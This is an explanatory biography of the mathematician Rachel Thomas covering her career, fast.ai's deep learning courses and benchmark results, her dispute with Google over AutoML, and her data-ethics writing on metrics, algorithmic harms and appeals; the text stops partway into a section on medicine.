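# Rachel Thomas: mathematician, co-founder of fast.ai and data ethics director

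## Who is Rachel Thomas, and what did she do before fast.ai?

Rachel Thomas is an American mathematician and data scientist. In 2016 she and the entrepreneur Jeremy Howard founded fast.ai, a small group that teaches deep learning to people outside elite institutions, and she later became founding director of the University of San Francisco's Center for Applied Data Ethics. In August 2026 Thomas announced in *My friends all hate AI; I just joined an AI startup* that she had joined Answer.AI, the company that fast.ai is now part of, to work on AI in education. Before fast.ai, she worked in pure mathematics, energy trading and ride-hailing software, and at a coding school. Her two universities confirm her degrees, but the only sources for most of the jobs are her own account and the short biographies that conferences and interviewers publish.

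### Mathematics at Swarthmore and Duke

Thomas grew up in Texas and learned to program in C++ at 16. She earned her first degree at Swarthmore College in Pennsylvania, not at Duke University as some web profiles state. The college's *Rachel Thomas '05 Among Top 20 Women Advancing A.I. Research* places her in the class of 2005. She majored in mathematics and minored in computer science, and in *I was an AI researcher. Now, I am an immunology student* (2023) she says she also studied linguistics. In an interview with OnlineEducation.com, *Rachel Thomas, Founder of fast.ai & Assistant Professor*, she credits two Swarthmore mathematicians, Janet Talvacchia and Cheryl Grood, with encouraging her and advising her about graduate school.

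Thomas finished a PhD in mathematics at Duke in 2010, advised by Michael Reed and Jonathan Mattingly. Her thesis, *Time-Scaled Stochastic Input to Biochemical Reaction Networks*, is about chemical reactions like those inside a cell, where the product of one reaction feeds the next. When there are enough molecules, differential equations can describe how fast the amount of each substance changes. The amounts often never settle, because the supply from outside keeps changing. Hormones and nerve signals vary over seconds or minutes, meals and daily rhythms over hours or days, and diet, disease and pollution over years. Thomas asked how much of this fluctuation reaches the substances inside the network, and how the answer depends on whether the input changes faster or slower than the reactions run.

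A toy case with a single substance gives the idea. Let X be the amount of the substance and I(t) its randomly varying inflow, and suppose the cell clears the substance at a rate proportional to how much is there, with constant k:

dX/dt = I(t) − kX

If the inflow fluctuates much faster than the cell can clear X, the highs and lows cancel before X can change much, so X barely varies. If the inflow changes slowly, X keeps up with it and stays close to I/k, so its variance (the usual measure of how widely a quantity swings) is close to the variance of the input divided by k². Thomas proved similar results for several families of network, including simple chains, reversible chains and certain nonlinear systems. In all of them, the variance inside the network goes to zero as the input speeds up and approaches that of the input, up to a scaling factor, as the input slows down.

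She described her thesis as entirely theoretical, with no computation. But she also did some applied biology at Duke, where a Howard Hughes Medical Institute fellowship supported her while she modelled cell processes. Her publications include a mathematical model of how the body makes and uses the antioxidant glutathione. At the time, she wanted to become a mathematics professor. Years later, she told Sanyam Bhutani in an interview that the PhD had been useful as a credential, but that she had used little of what she studied for it.

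During her doctorate she also interned at RTI International, a non-profit research institute, where she built Markov models to evaluate HIV treatment protocols. A Markov model of a disease sorts patients into a few states, such as early infection, advanced infection and death, and assigns a probability to each move between states over a fixed period, such as a month. Its defining assumption is that these probabilities depend only on a patient's present state, not on how the patient reached it. A treatment protocol changes some of the probabilities, so the modeller can simulate a group of patients under each protocol and compare how many are alive and well after, say, ten years. The internship is known from biographical profiles, which do not describe the results of her modelling.

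### From energy trading to Uber

After Duke, Thomas worked for about two years in energy trading as a quantitative analyst, or quant, someone who builds mathematical models for traders or investors. Energy traders buy and sell electricity and fuel, often for later delivery, at prices that change with the weather, demand and power station breakdowns. A quant tries to turn data on these factors into estimates that traders can act on. According to speaker biographies, Thomas worked for the energy company Exelon, where she collected data from the internet and built models to inform the traders. Thomas herself usually writes only that she was a quant in energy trading.

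She liked programming and working with data best, and liked the large company's bureaucracy and outdated in-house software much less. In February 2012 she went to Strata, a data science conference, and came away star-struck by people who had left academia or big firms to join start-ups. In her 2023 account, Thomas attributes the change to machine learning, which captivated her so much that she abruptly moved across the country to San Francisco. According to her speaker biography for TEDxSanFrancisco, she sold everything to make the move.

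Machine learning is a way to get a computer to do a task without writing out the rules. A programmer building a spam filter by hand would list suspicious words. With machine learning, the programmer supplies thousands of messages that people have already marked as spam or not spam, and an algorithm adjusts a model until its outputs match the labels. Ideally, the model then also works well on new messages.

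Thomas had a PhD related to probability but had never taken a statistics class. She has recalled being so puzzled by the advertising term "impression" (one display of one advert) that she couldn't get to the logic of an interview question. She was turned down for the jobs she most wanted. In March 2012 she accepted an analyst post at a start-up, with an informal understanding that she could move into data science later. The company had a weekly reading group working through a standard machine learning textbook, and she spent the rest of her time on meetups, workshops and online courses. She has acknowledged that being a US citizen with no student debt and, at the time, no children made the move into data science feasible.

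A year later she got what she called, on paper, her dream job, as a combined data scientist and software engineer at a start-up with fascinating datasets. She doesn't name the company in that account, but the timing fits 2013, the usual date given for her arrival at the ride-hailing firm Uber. An online encyclopedia entry says she developed Uber's driver interface and its "surge" algorithms, which raise fares when riders outnumber available drivers. The entry cites an OnlineEducation.com interview, but *Rachel Thomas, Founder of fast.ai & Assistant Professor* calls her only an early engineer at Uber. A Forbes profile reproduced by Swarthmore College calls her a "data scientist, & backend engineer", which is an odd fit with building the screens that drivers see, because backend engineers work on servers. Her own website says "early data scientist and software engineer" and doesn't mention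 surge pricing. She may well have worked on it, since a data scientist at Uber in its early years could hardly have avoided the subject, but the claim is best left out of any summary of her career because no good source supports it.

Also in 2013, Thomas became interested in deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results, applies a simple non-linear function and passes a new list to the next layer. For a photograph, the first list is the brightness of the pixels and the last might be the probabilities that the picture shows a cat or a dog. Training repeatedly compares the output with the right answer and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the error. In a lay explanation for OnlineEducation.com, Thomas said multi-layered networks were getting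 world-class results at identifying objects in pictures, translating text and understanding speech.

Thomas told Bhutani that deep learning caught her attention because people were starting to win Kaggle competitions with it. Kaggle is a website where organisations post a dataset and a prediction problem, and entrants compete to score best on data they have not seen, so a method wins on its results whatever its reputation. Thomas was already working in machine learning and could see the practical potential, but the field felt exclusive to her and practical information was hard to find. According to the profile that Swarthmore College reproduces, there were virtually no educational resources online when she began. Papers and theory existed, but a working programmer needed to know how to get a network to train properly on a real problem. She later described fast.ai's main course as the resource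 she wished her younger self had had.

### Why women leave tech

By 2015 Thomas had left Uber and was teaching software development at Hackbright Academy, a San Francisco coding school for women, as a senior instructor and cohort manager. She loved the job. She had been less happy at tech companies, and at one of them she was unhappy enough to hire a career counsellor and look for ways to leave. In *A Decade of Writing Stuff That People, To My Surprise, Actually Read* (2025), Thomas describes herself in 2015 as burnt out and frustrated with how people talked about women in tech. She spent nine months researching and writing a reply, which is the earliest post in her website's archive, dated 27 July 2015.

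In her essay *If you think women in tech is just a pipeline problem*, Thomas argued that women who can already code are leaving tech, and that training more of them does little good if companies keep driving them out. Her main statistic was that 41% of women in tech eventually leave the field, compared with 17% of men. She was responding to the idea that tech companies employ few women because few girls learn to code, and that the remedy is therefore more coding classes for girls.

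She credited these numbers to the Harvard Business Review. They probably go back to "The Athena Factor", a 2008 report that found mid-career to be the most dangerous point for women, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why women are leaving the tech industry in droves* (2014). If so, the data were at least seven years old when Thomas used them. The wording also changed from "eventually" in the essay to "within 10 years" in a later interview, which is a different claim.

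Suppose a company hires equal numbers of men and women and loses them at these rates. Of every 100 women and 100 men hired, 59 women and 83 men remain, so women end up as about 42% of the staff. If women are instead 18% of those hired, which is the national share of women among computer science majors that Thomas gives in the same essay, the same losses reduce their share to between 13% and 14%. Attrition widens the gap, but on these figures the shortage at the point of entry accounts for more of it. This doesn't refute the essay, because its title rejects only the idea that the pipeline is "just" the problem, and a bad reputation among women already in the industry may well discourage others from applying. It does mean that the pipeline matters more than a reader might gather from the essay.

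Thomas drew on two surveys to explain why women leave. Kieran Snyder (2014) collected the experiences of 716 women who left tech and concluded that they were unhappy with the work environment but had not lost interest in the work. Nadya Fouad surveyed 5,300 women who had earned engineering degrees in the previous 50 years. Thomas now writes that 38% of them no longer work as engineers, but GenderAvenger's *If you think women in tech is just a pipeline problem*, a web page recommending the essay, preserves what appears to be an earlier wording, in which only 38% still did. In the GenderAvenger version, the women in Snyder's survey also cite discriminatory environments as their main reason for leaving, whereas Snyder wrote that only some felt discriminated against and that most reported the milder discomfort of not fitting in. The present text, which describes most of the women as "unhappy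 with the work environment", is closer to what Snyder found. However, a sample of women who left cannot show whether the men who left had the same complaints.

The experiments in the essay are stronger evidence, but they show only that people judge identical work differently by gender, not how many resignations result. In one, investors heard identical business pitches in a man's or a woman's voice and preferred the man's by 68% to 32%. In another, Yale researchers asked science faculty to assess applications for a laboratory manager's job that were identical except for a randomly assigned name. The faculty rated the "male" applicants as more competent and offered them more money. In a third, people assessed candidates for police chief. When the man had more street experience and the woman more formal education, the assessors decided that street experience mattered more; when the researchers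 swapped the names, they decided that education did. The bias shrank when assessors had to set their criteria before seeing the applications, and this became one of Thomas's main recommendations to companies. She also wanted them to train managers, stop relying on employees to nominate themselves for promotion, and publish retention figures alongside hiring figures.

In her next big essay on the subject, *The Real Reason Women Quit Tech (and How to Address It)*, Thomas (2016) argued more specifically that women leave because they cannot advance. In a study of 4,000 women who had recently changed jobs, the most common reason for leaving was concern about a lack of opportunities for advancement. Deutsche Bank had assumed that its senior women were leaving for a better work-life balance, but discovered that competitors were offering them higher-ranking jobs that the bank had not considered them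 for.

The most useful part of the 2016 essay is its criticism of mentoring, a popular remedy then and now. Thomas cited a study that followed graduates of top business schools between 2008 and 2010. Women were more likely than men to have mentors, but mentoring was associated with promotion only for the men. The women's mentors advised them on how to change themselves, while the men's endorsed them in public and helped them plan career moves. Thomas recommended *sponsorship*, in which a senior person uses their influence on someone's behalf. She reported that women in tech with a sponsor are 200% more likely to see their ideas implemented. That is only a correlation, and executives presumably like to sponsor people who are already doing well. Her best practical case is the software company Intuit, where women were a third as likely as men to be ready for promotion. Senior engineers picked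 out promising women and prepared them for specific higher roles, and within a year the gap in readiness had closed. This is a single before-and-after comparison, but Intuit did try a remedy and measure the result.

The 2015 essay found readers at once. Hackbright's blog carried an excerpt the next day (Rajai, 2015). A day later, in *Women in Tech* (2015), mathbabe, another mathematician who had worked in tech, agreed that the environment was the problem and added complaints about maternity policies and long hours. Thomas had not expected this response. As a mathematician she was used to nobody reading what she wrote, and she had avoided college courses that required essays. A decade later she still counted the essay as her most popular piece, and she credits it and her other posts with getting her interviewed by Wired on diversity in tech and on AI. By October 2016 she was also writing about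 deep learning education. Her list of posts includes "Providing a Good Education in Deep Learning", dated four days after the essay on why women quit.

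## What did she build at fast.ai?

Thomas and Howard launched fast.ai in October 2016 because they thought too few people could use deep learning, and that those few were mostly working on the wrong problems. Howard had recently left Enlitic, a company he had founded to apply deep learning to medical diagnosis. He wrote in *Launching fast.ai* (2016) that during his two years there he had found training a network slow and hit-or-miss, even for top practitioners, with no mature tools to help. He wanted experts in other fields to use deep learning themselves, since they know which problems matter, have access to the data and understand the obstacles to solving them. One of his examples was medical imaging in Africa, where he counted 14 paediatric radiologists.

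Thomas had found the field hard to enter even with a maths PhD and a data science job. In Scale Events' *fast.ai* (2021), a conversation between the two founders, she described its practitioners as a homogeneous group who had studied with the same few PhD advisers at a handful of universities. Howard said they were working on social networks, advertising and photo sharing, and asked who was working on disaster resilience or access to water. Both also feared a repeat of the Industrial Revolution, when the owners of capital got the new machines first and many other people were worse off for decades.

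The founders paid for fast.ai themselves. The Economist's *New schemes teach the masses to build AI* (2018) calls it a non-profit, and Howard has used the word too, but legally it was an ordinary company. When a student asked about this in the forum thread *Is a nonprofit?*, Howard replied that it made no profit because it had no revenue, and that he and Thomas had no time to register it as a charity. The University of San Francisco (USF) helped by hosting the course, Amazon by giving computing credits, and companies by sponsoring scholarships. In November 2024 fast.ai joined Answer.AI, as Howard announced in *A New Chapter for fast.ai* (2024).

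### Practical Deep Learning for Coders

The group began with a course, partly to find out where people got stuck. Thomas explained the teaching method in her October 2016 post on deep learning education. Technical courses usually teach every component before students build anything. Few deep learning resources existed then, and several of them opened with theorems and the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how a function curves, and never got to working code. Thomas compared this to making children study musical notation for a decade before letting them hear any music, an image she took from the mathematician Paul Lockhart. She took the idea of teaching "the whole game" from the Harvard education researcher David Perkins. Children learn baseball this way, starting to play with a rough idea of the game and picking up the finer rules as they go.

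A first lesson on telling cats from dogs shows how this works. The student starts with a folder of labelled photographs and a network already trained on a much larger collection. A few lines of code adapt the network to the new photographs. The student has to choose only one setting, the learning rate, which controls how far each round of training moves the weights. The software draws a chart that shows where a good value lies. The student then tries the network on photographs it has not seen, and now has a working classifier but hardly any theory. Later lessons explain what the layers compute and how training reduces the error, until the student can write the whole training procedure from scratch.

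According to fast.ai's *About this course*, students in the 2018 version used deep learning on their own problems in week 1 and began to learn why it works in week 2. They needed a year of coding experience and about ten hours a week for seven weeks. The current course page, *Practical Deep Learning*, lists the same coding requirement and adds only school mathematics.

Thomas and Howard recall that some deep learning specialists accused them of dumbing the subject down and giving people false hope. They answered that the course covered the details later. In spring 2017, students were learning to read and implement new research papers during the course. Thomas also drew on her own experience of starting to learn deep learning, when she had enjoyed the theorems and proofs but they had not helped her build models. Many former students went on to publish papers or found companies, which shows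 that people without a maths PhD can learn to do useful work this way. Showing that they learned more than they would have from a conventional course would require comparing similar students.

The first classes met on Monday evenings at USF's Data Institute and were open to people outside the university's degree programmes. fast.ai then put the recordings online for free, and the audience grew quickly:

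| Date | Figure | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 50,000 students | Title of Thomas's keynote at JupyterCon |
| 2018 | More than 100,000 students | Conference biography and The Economist |
| 2019 | More than 200,000 "non-ML experts" helped | Abstract of Thomas's keynote to an AutoML workshop |

The 2017 figure comes from Thomas's *How the Jupyter Notebook helped teach deep learning to 50,000 students* (2017), and the 2018 biography is on the conference site Sched. The 2019 figure, from Thomas's *Lessons Learned from Helping 200,000 non-ML experts use ML* (2019), covers people reached through research and software as well as teaching. However, IVADO, a Canadian research consortium, gives it in an undated biography as the number of people who had taken the course. All these numbers probably originate with fast.ai, and "taken" could mean anything from watching one video to finishing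 the course. The course page now lists six million video views, but a student who watches seven lessons counts at least seven times.

### Which parts were hers?

Howard is the main teacher of the flagship course and leads development of fastai, the group's software library. He also wrote the first version of ULMFiT, a method for training a language model on general text such as Wikipedia and then adapting it to a particular task. By his account, Sebastian Ruder, then a PhD student, wrote most of the paper. fast.ai's *About* page credits the library and ULMFiT to Howard and lists him as co-author of the textbook, *Deep Learning for Coders with fastai and PyTorch*. Thomas contributed to its ethics chapter.

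An online encyclopedia entry credits Thomas with creating the first open access machine learning library, but she didn't create the library and it wasn't the first. The entry cites ZDNet's *Fast.ai's software could radically democratize AI*, an article about Howard's release of fastai 1.0 in 2018, which describes the software as built on top of PyTorch, an existing library from Facebook. Thomas had discussed scikit-learn, an older open library, in a post a year earlier. The entry also credits her with the first university-accredited "open access certificate" in deep learning, but only students who attended in person could get USF's certificate.

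The project most clearly hers is a course in computational linear algebra, the business of getting computers to do matrix calculations quickly and accurately enough. She and Howard developed the material for a USF master's programme, and she released it online with her own lectures, as Thomas described in *New fast.ai course* (2017). One exercise separates the people in a surveillance video from the background. Put the pixels of each frame into one column of a matrix M, then look for two matrices that add up to it:

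M = L + S

The background hardly changes, so the columns of L should be nearly alike. People take up only a small part of each frame, so S should be mostly zeros. An algorithm that searches for a pair with these two properties can separate the moving figures without a description of what a person looks like. Other lessons teach how to reconstruct medical scans from X-ray readings and rank web pages as Google's original algorithm did.

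In *Applying AI to Immune Cell Networks* (2024), Thomas recalled developing a course on language processing in 2019 with Howard and Sylvain Gugger, a former student who had joined the core team. The course ran from traditional methods to the transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT. It also covered bias and disinformation, according to AIhub's *fast ai release new courses and more* (2020).

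She wrote much of the group's practical advice too. In a 2017 article, she explained how to choose a validation set, the data held back to check a model during development. A careless choice can make a useless model look excellent. A shop predicting next month's sales, for instance, should hold back the most recent weeks. If it holds back random days instead, the model can do well by filling gaps between days in its training data, which is much easier than forecasting.

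Thomas was also the main spokesperson for the fellowships that fast.ai and USF offered from the first course. Diversity fellowships waived some or all of the tuition for women, people of colour, LGBTQ people and veterans, and later for people with disabilities. International fellows joined the classes remotely for free. In January 2017, after President Trump banned entry from seven countries, Thomas invited people from all seven to apply in *Diversity and International Fellowships for Deep Learning Part 2* (2017). In support of the fellowships, she cited a study of 366 companies in which ethnically diverse firms were 35% more likely to do well financially. This is a correlation, and successful firms may find it easier to recruit widely. Her better argument, in Swarthmore College's *deep thinker* profile (2018), was that a homogeneous group of developers builds its own biases into its tools.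 Her example was a photo app whose "hot" filter lightened people's skin.

The first international fellow, the Pakistani language researcher Samar Haider, later assembled more than 150 million tokens (words and word-like units) of Urdu text. He used them to train numerical representations of Urdu words, which he described as the first of their kind. Many of the other projects described in Thomas's *Deep Learning* (2017) were still plans. By the following autumn, more than 70 people had applied for the diversity places, and sponsors included Amazon and Facebook, as Thomas reported in *New Opportunities For New Deep Learning Practitioners* (2018). One fellow, Sarada Lee, was an accountant in Perth, Australia, who had taught herself to code. She started a study group in her living room that worked through the online course and had 280 members within a year.

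### Could small teams compete?

At a San Francisco conference in 2018, Thomas argued that AI does not require a PhD, a huge dataset or expensive computers, and gave examples of systems built without them, according to MIT Technology Review's *The startup diversifying the AI workforce beyond just "techies"*. In her TEDxSanFrancisco talk that year, "Artificial Intelligence needs all of us", she described her fears about AI and called for people of all backgrounds to get involved.

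The best evidence for her view came that spring from DAWNBench, a Stanford University competition to train models as quickly and cheaply as possible. One task required 94% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories such as frogs and aeroplanes. fast.ai's team won on both speed and cost. Stanford DAWN's results table shows one run that took 2 minutes 54 seconds and cost $1.18 on a machine with eight graphics processors (GPUs), and another that took 6 minutes 45 seconds and cost 26 cents on one GPU. The table lists Howard, Andrew Shaw, Brett Koonce and Gugger as the team, but not Thomas.

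According to a summary of the DAWNBench results, the speed-up was 52 times, measured from an entry that took two and a half hours. Some of that came from better hardware, because the earlier entry used a single older GPU. In a fairer comparison, fast.ai was ten times faster on one GPU than a January entry from DIUX, a Pentagon technology unit, which took 68 minutes on one GPU of the same model.

Much of the gain came from an idea the field had overlooked. Leslie Smith of the US Naval Research Laboratory had found that networks can train several times faster if the learning rate rises slowly to unusually high values, but no academic venue had accepted his paper. Howard recounted in *Training Imagenet in 3 hours for USD 25* (2018) that Gugger implemented the method within 24 hours of a class discussion, and that the group entered the competition with ten days to go.

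Money still mattered on ImageNet, a much larger image collection with 1,000 categories. fast.ai trained a model on it in 2 hours 57 minutes with one machine, slightly less time than Intel needed with 128, but Google took half an hour on its own specialised chips, according to NVIDIA's *ImageNet in 18 minutes for the masses*. In August, Howard, Shaw and the DIU researcher Yaroslav Bulatov cut the time to 18 minutes on 128 rented GPUs, for about $40, as Howard reported in *Now anyone can train Imagenet in 18 minutes* (2018).

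So a few part-time students with an experienced leader could beat large companies at a well-defined task. The 26 cents covers only the winning run, though, not the many experiments that Amazon's credits helped pay for. Howard concluded that real advances consistently come from doing things differently, not from doing them bigger, and Thomas repeated the point. It has proved to be a poor general rule, since the language models of the following years owed a great deal to more data and computing power.

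### The argument with Google over AutoML

In July 2018 Thomas published a three-part series disputing Google's account of how to make machine learning available to everyone. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had written in 2017 that hundreds of thousands of developers might be designing new neural networks for their own needs within three to five years. Jeff Dean, then its head of AI, had suggested that a hundred times more computing power might replace machine learning expertise. Both were referring to *neural architecture search*, in which an algorithm proposes a design for a network, trains it, scores its performance and uses the score to propose a better one. Google sold a product partly based on this technique as AutoML, an older term for automating parts of machine learning.

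The search can take a huge amount of computing power. Google's researchers ran 450 GPUs for a week to find one design, AmoebaNet. Thomas thought most people should use *transfer learning* instead, as the students in the cats-and-dogs lesson do. They take a network that has already learned to detect useful features, such as edges and corners, and retrain it on a much smaller dataset of their own.

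She called transfer learning the opposite of searching for a new network design for every problem. Transfer learning relies on one design working for many similar problems, and she saw no evidence for the opposing assumption that every dataset needs its own. A newly designed network also has no trained weights to reuse, so its owner must train it from scratch, which takes more data. Thomas was happy for a few researchers to run searches and publish the results for everyone else to adapt.

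Her other main objection was that choosing a design is rarely the hard part. She listed more than 30 steps in a machine learning project and said that two of the most time-consuming were cleaning the data and getting a model to train at all. She also noted that Google sells computing power, so it profits if people believe they need a lot of it. She acknowledged that this is a reason to check Google's claims but not evidence against them. Her technical evidence was stronger. A newer search method called DARTS had matched AmoebaNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 using 4 GPU-days of computing, compared with AmoebaNet's 3,150.

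The series had readers in the industry, and Fast Forward Labs' *automated machine learning hype now reality later* (2018) cited fast.ai on the subject the following month. But calling the two techniques "opposites" was too strong, since Google's own product combined them, as Thomas acknowledged. In *Transfer Learning with Neural AutoML*, Wong, Houlsby and Lu (2018) also made the search more than ten times faster on many new tasks by reusing what it had learned on earlier ones. This weakens her objection about cost, but it doesn't show that ordinary users need a search at all.

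Thomas had been nervous about contradicting two of Google's leaders, but the series led to an invitation to give a keynote at the 2019 AutoML workshop of ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Her message was that fast.ai had helped 200,000 people without using any methods from the AutoML literature.

In 2025 Thomas wrote that events had proved her right, because transfer learning is now a cornerstone of machine learning and automated architecture search is not in common use. She is right about transfer learning. Adapting a model someone else has trained is now a standard way to work with text and images, and it has helped small teams in particular. In her 2024 article, for example, she describes two researchers who adapted a language model trained on scientific papers to extract facts about immune cells. Her claim about architecture search is plausible, but she gives no usage figures.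 Dean's broader idea looks better now than it did in 2018. AI systems trained with enormous computing power can write and tune machine learning code, so computation has replaced some of the expertise he was talking about, though mostly not through architecture search.

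## What did she do as a data ethics director, and what does she argue about AI's harms?

From 2019, Thomas wrote mostly about the people affected by deep learning. In August of that year she became founding director of USF's Center for Applied Data Ethics (CADE). Data ethics is the study of the harms and duties that arise when companies and governments use data and algorithms on people. Thomas had spent three years spreading deep learning, and people often asked her whether that was dangerous. In *USF Launches New Center of Applied Data Ethics* (2019), she replied that the danger was a homogeneous, exclusive group designing technology that affects everyone. She pointed out that companies such as Amazon and Facebook hire people with elite backgrounds and still do widespread harm.

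### The Center for Applied Data Ethics

Craig Newmark Philanthropies, the foundation of the founder of the classified-ads site craigslist, gave $750,000 for the first year, according to the University of San Francisco (2019). Thomas planned public seminars, a policy workshop, an evening course and year-long research fellowships. She decided against writing AI ethics principles because plenty already existed. USF also added a compulsory data ethics course to its data science master's programme, which, unlike the public events, reached people who had not sought out the subject.

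Thomas booked Deborah Raji, who had helped measure the error rates of commercial facial recognition, to open the seminars. Tech employees, activists, graduate students and local government staff attended the policy workshop in November 2019, and at least one attendee came from France. Thomas then published recommendations for governments on the Center for Applied Data Ethics blog. She advised them, among other things, to listen to local communities, beware of non-disclosure agreements that obscure how public agencies work, and not let software designers make policy decisions by default.

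In June 2020 Thomas announced three full-time fellows in *Introducing the first cohort of USF CADE Data Ethics Research Fellows* (2020). Ali Alkhatib had trained in computer science and anthropology, Razvan Amironesei was a philosopher who studied the history of datasets, and Nana Young was a bioethicist working on global health. A month later Newmark's foundation gave another $500,000, according to the University of San Francisco's *Craig Newmark Philanthropies Renews Support for Center for Applied Data Ethics* (2020). This brought the foundation's total to $1.25 million for two years.

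Alkhatib succeeded her as director. An undated staff page of the Center for Applied Data Ethics gives him that title and lists Thomas under "past affiliates". No source gives the date she left, but it was probably in 2021. Boston Review, which published an article of hers in January 2021, lists her as founding director, though people tend to keep that title after they leave. Her slides from a talk in late 2021 come from the Queensland University of Technology in Australia. The center is now called the Center for AI & Data Ethics, and its director is Robert Clements, an assistant professor in the same master's programme. Its researchers are collecting real cases of bias, privacy problems and other harms for use in teaching.

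### When a measure becomes the target

Seven weeks after announcing CADE, Thomas published the post *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI* (2019). A metric is a number used to represent a goal, as when clicks are used to represent interest. She and David Uminsky, a colleague at USF, expanded the post into *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI* (2020), which the journal Patterns published in 2022.

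Thomas and Uminsky start from Goodhart's law. In the early 1970s, central banks tried to control inflation by setting targets for monetary quantities that had moved in step with it. In most cases the relationship then broke down. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975, and it is usually quoted in Marilyn Strathern's wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Training a neural network means reducing one number, the cost function, which measures how wrong the outputs are, so in deep learning a measure is the target by definition. Thomas and Uminsky conclude that AI increases any risks that come with optimising metrics.

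Test scores show why chasing a metric can damage the goal. Let a teacher's score S be the sum of her true effect on her pupils, T, and luck, L, each measured from the average:

S = T + L

If T and L are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally, teachers who score 10 points above the mean are, on average, only 5 points better than the mean. A school that hires the top scorers is therefore selecting for luck as well as skill. Thomas and Uminsky cite a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant that covers this mechanism and three others. A measure may track the goal over the normal range but not at the extreme. For example, some test practice goes with good teaching, but a year of only test practice does not. A change may also raise the measure without affecting the goal, as when a teacher moves to a richer district. Finally, people may cheat, as teachers and principals in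 at least six US states did by altering their students' scores.

Thomas and Uminsky argue that metrics are only proxies, that people game them, that they favour the short term, and that many of the ones tech companies use come from addictive websites. In one of their cases, researchers tried to predict strokes from medical records and found that accidental injuries and colonoscopies were among the best predictors. The records showed who had received a diagnosis, not who had had a stroke, so the model had mostly learned to identify people who use a lot of healthcare. In another, the bank Wells Fargo wanted lasting customer relationships and measured them by how many extra products it sold each customer. Under intense pressure to sell, its staff opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts. On clicks, Thomas and Uminsky cite the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, who likened recommendation algorithms to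 a school cafeteria that keeps serving crisps and sweets because children keep eating them.

Their clearest numbers come from England's health service in the 2000s, when the government set hospitals a target for waiting times in emergency departments. Official figures showed 90% of patients being seen within four hours, but only 69% of patients in a survey said they had been seen that fast. If the patients were right, 31% had waited longer than four hours, rather than 10%, and the official figures missed about two-thirds of the long waits.

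Hospitals improved their reported waiting times in several ways. Some kept patients waiting in queues of ambulances. Some put stretchers in hallways and classified them as beds. Others cancelled planned operations to free staff for the emergency room, which delayed care for patients the target didn't cover. Patients may misremember how long they waited or start the clock earlier than the hospital does, so gaming may not explain the whole gap between their reports and the hospitals' figures. Thomas and Uminsky also don't report whether actual waits got shorter under the target.

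The hospital, the bank and the schools that altered scores did not use AI, so these cases support Goodhart's law but not the claim that AI makes the problem worse. The paper's best evidence for that claim is YouTube. Google treated time spent watching as a sign that viewers were happy. According to Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, this rewarded conspiracy theories, because people who have come to distrust the rest of the media watch more YouTube. The algorithm could produce this result without anyone at the company intending it.

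Another piece of the YouTube evidence is weaker. In one week of April 2019, Chaslot collected 84,695 videos, and one from the Russian state outlet RT was an extreme outlier in how many channels led viewers to it. Thomas wrote that this strongly suggested RT had gamed the algorithm, but an outlier can have other causes, and the video had only about 55,000 views.

Thomas and Uminsky recommend using several metrics at once, adding people's own accounts of what happened, and involving the people a system will affect. The published version also recommends external audits of algorithms. One of their examples is the law firm Clifford Chance, which stopped basing bonuses on billable hours alone and adopted seven criteria, including mentoring and quality of work. Seven criteria are harder to game than one, but Thomas and Uminsky also advise against combining metrics into a single score, which is often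 unavoidable. The firm still has to settle on one bonus for each lawyer, and training a neural network requires one number to minimise. The advice is therefore more useful to an organisation judging a finished system than to the engineers building it.

Thomas and Uminsky accept the objection that institutions cannot act without measures. A health service with millions of patients, for example, has to count something, or it will follow hunches and the loudest complaints. They write that it is "impossible to simply oppose metrics", and that data help people test ideas and get beyond gut instinct. Manheim's *Building less-flawed metrics* (2023) leans slightly further towards measurement, recommending that people rethink what a failing metric is for before giving up on numbers. Thomas and Uminsky offer no test for when a flawed metric is better than none, a choice many managers face.

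At a workshop summarised in *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020), Thomas contrasted how many students a course has taught with how much they understood. Her criticism fairly applies to fast.ai, which itself relied on student counts.

### Home care and teachers

In her 2025 retrospective, Thomas noted that she keeps returning to two cases. Both appear in "Five Things That Scare Me About AI" (Thomas, 2019), which describes what can happen when nobody can correct an algorithm.

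Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy, needed an aide to help her get out of bed, use the toilet and eat. The state brought in software to decide how much home care people should get, which cut her help by 20 hours a week. Officials gave her no explanation and no way to appeal. A long court case exposed errors in the software, and the state restored her hours and those of many others. The algorithm's creator, Brant Fries, earned royalties from it and blamed state policymakers. When a journalist asked whether there should be a way to explain the algorithm to people who lost care, he said it was probably something "we should do", and compared it to dusting under his bed.

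The other case is Sarah Wysocki, a fifth-grade teacher. Her school district dismissed her and more than 200 other teachers based on an algorithm's scores, two months after her assistant principal had praised her classroom in writing. Wysocki suspected that her pupils' previous teachers had inflated their results. If a class arrived with a falsified score of 75 when its true level was 60, and she raised it to 68, the record would show a 7-point fall even though her pupils had gained 8 points. Her suspicion is unproven, but someone hearing an appeal could have looked into it.

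Thomas concludes that an appeals process has to include someone with the power to change the outcome. She later added an example from France, where an algorithm for food benefits made errors in at least 60,000 cases. One woman's case manager agreed that she deserved the money but had no authority to reinstate it.

Thomas also wants penalties for the companies and agencies responsible. People warned Facebook from 2013 that users were inciting violence against an ethnic minority in Myanmar, and in 2015 the company had only four contractors who spoke Burmese. When Germany passed a law with fines of up to 50 million euros, Facebook hired 1,200 contractors there in under a year. Germany is also a much richer market, but the contrast suggests that the company could act quickly when it had a reason to.

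Neither of her two main cases depends on machine learning, and a badly programmed spreadsheet could have done the same damage. Thomas says she isn't very interested in what counts as AI, and that the same dynamics appear in simple and complex systems. That is reasonable if the remedy is an appeals process, but it means the cases are evidence about automated decisions in general. They also can't show how often such systems fail, or whether the caseworkers and principals who previously made these decisions did better.

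### Medicine and the missing patients

In January 2021, Boston Review published Thomas's article "Medicine's Machine Learning Problem". In an extract published as *Machine learning biases in health care threaten to further disempower patients* (2021), her main claim is that data science and machine learning worsen existing power imbalances. The people whose lives an algorithm changes have no say in building it, and in medicine they are often patients whom doctors already disbelieve.

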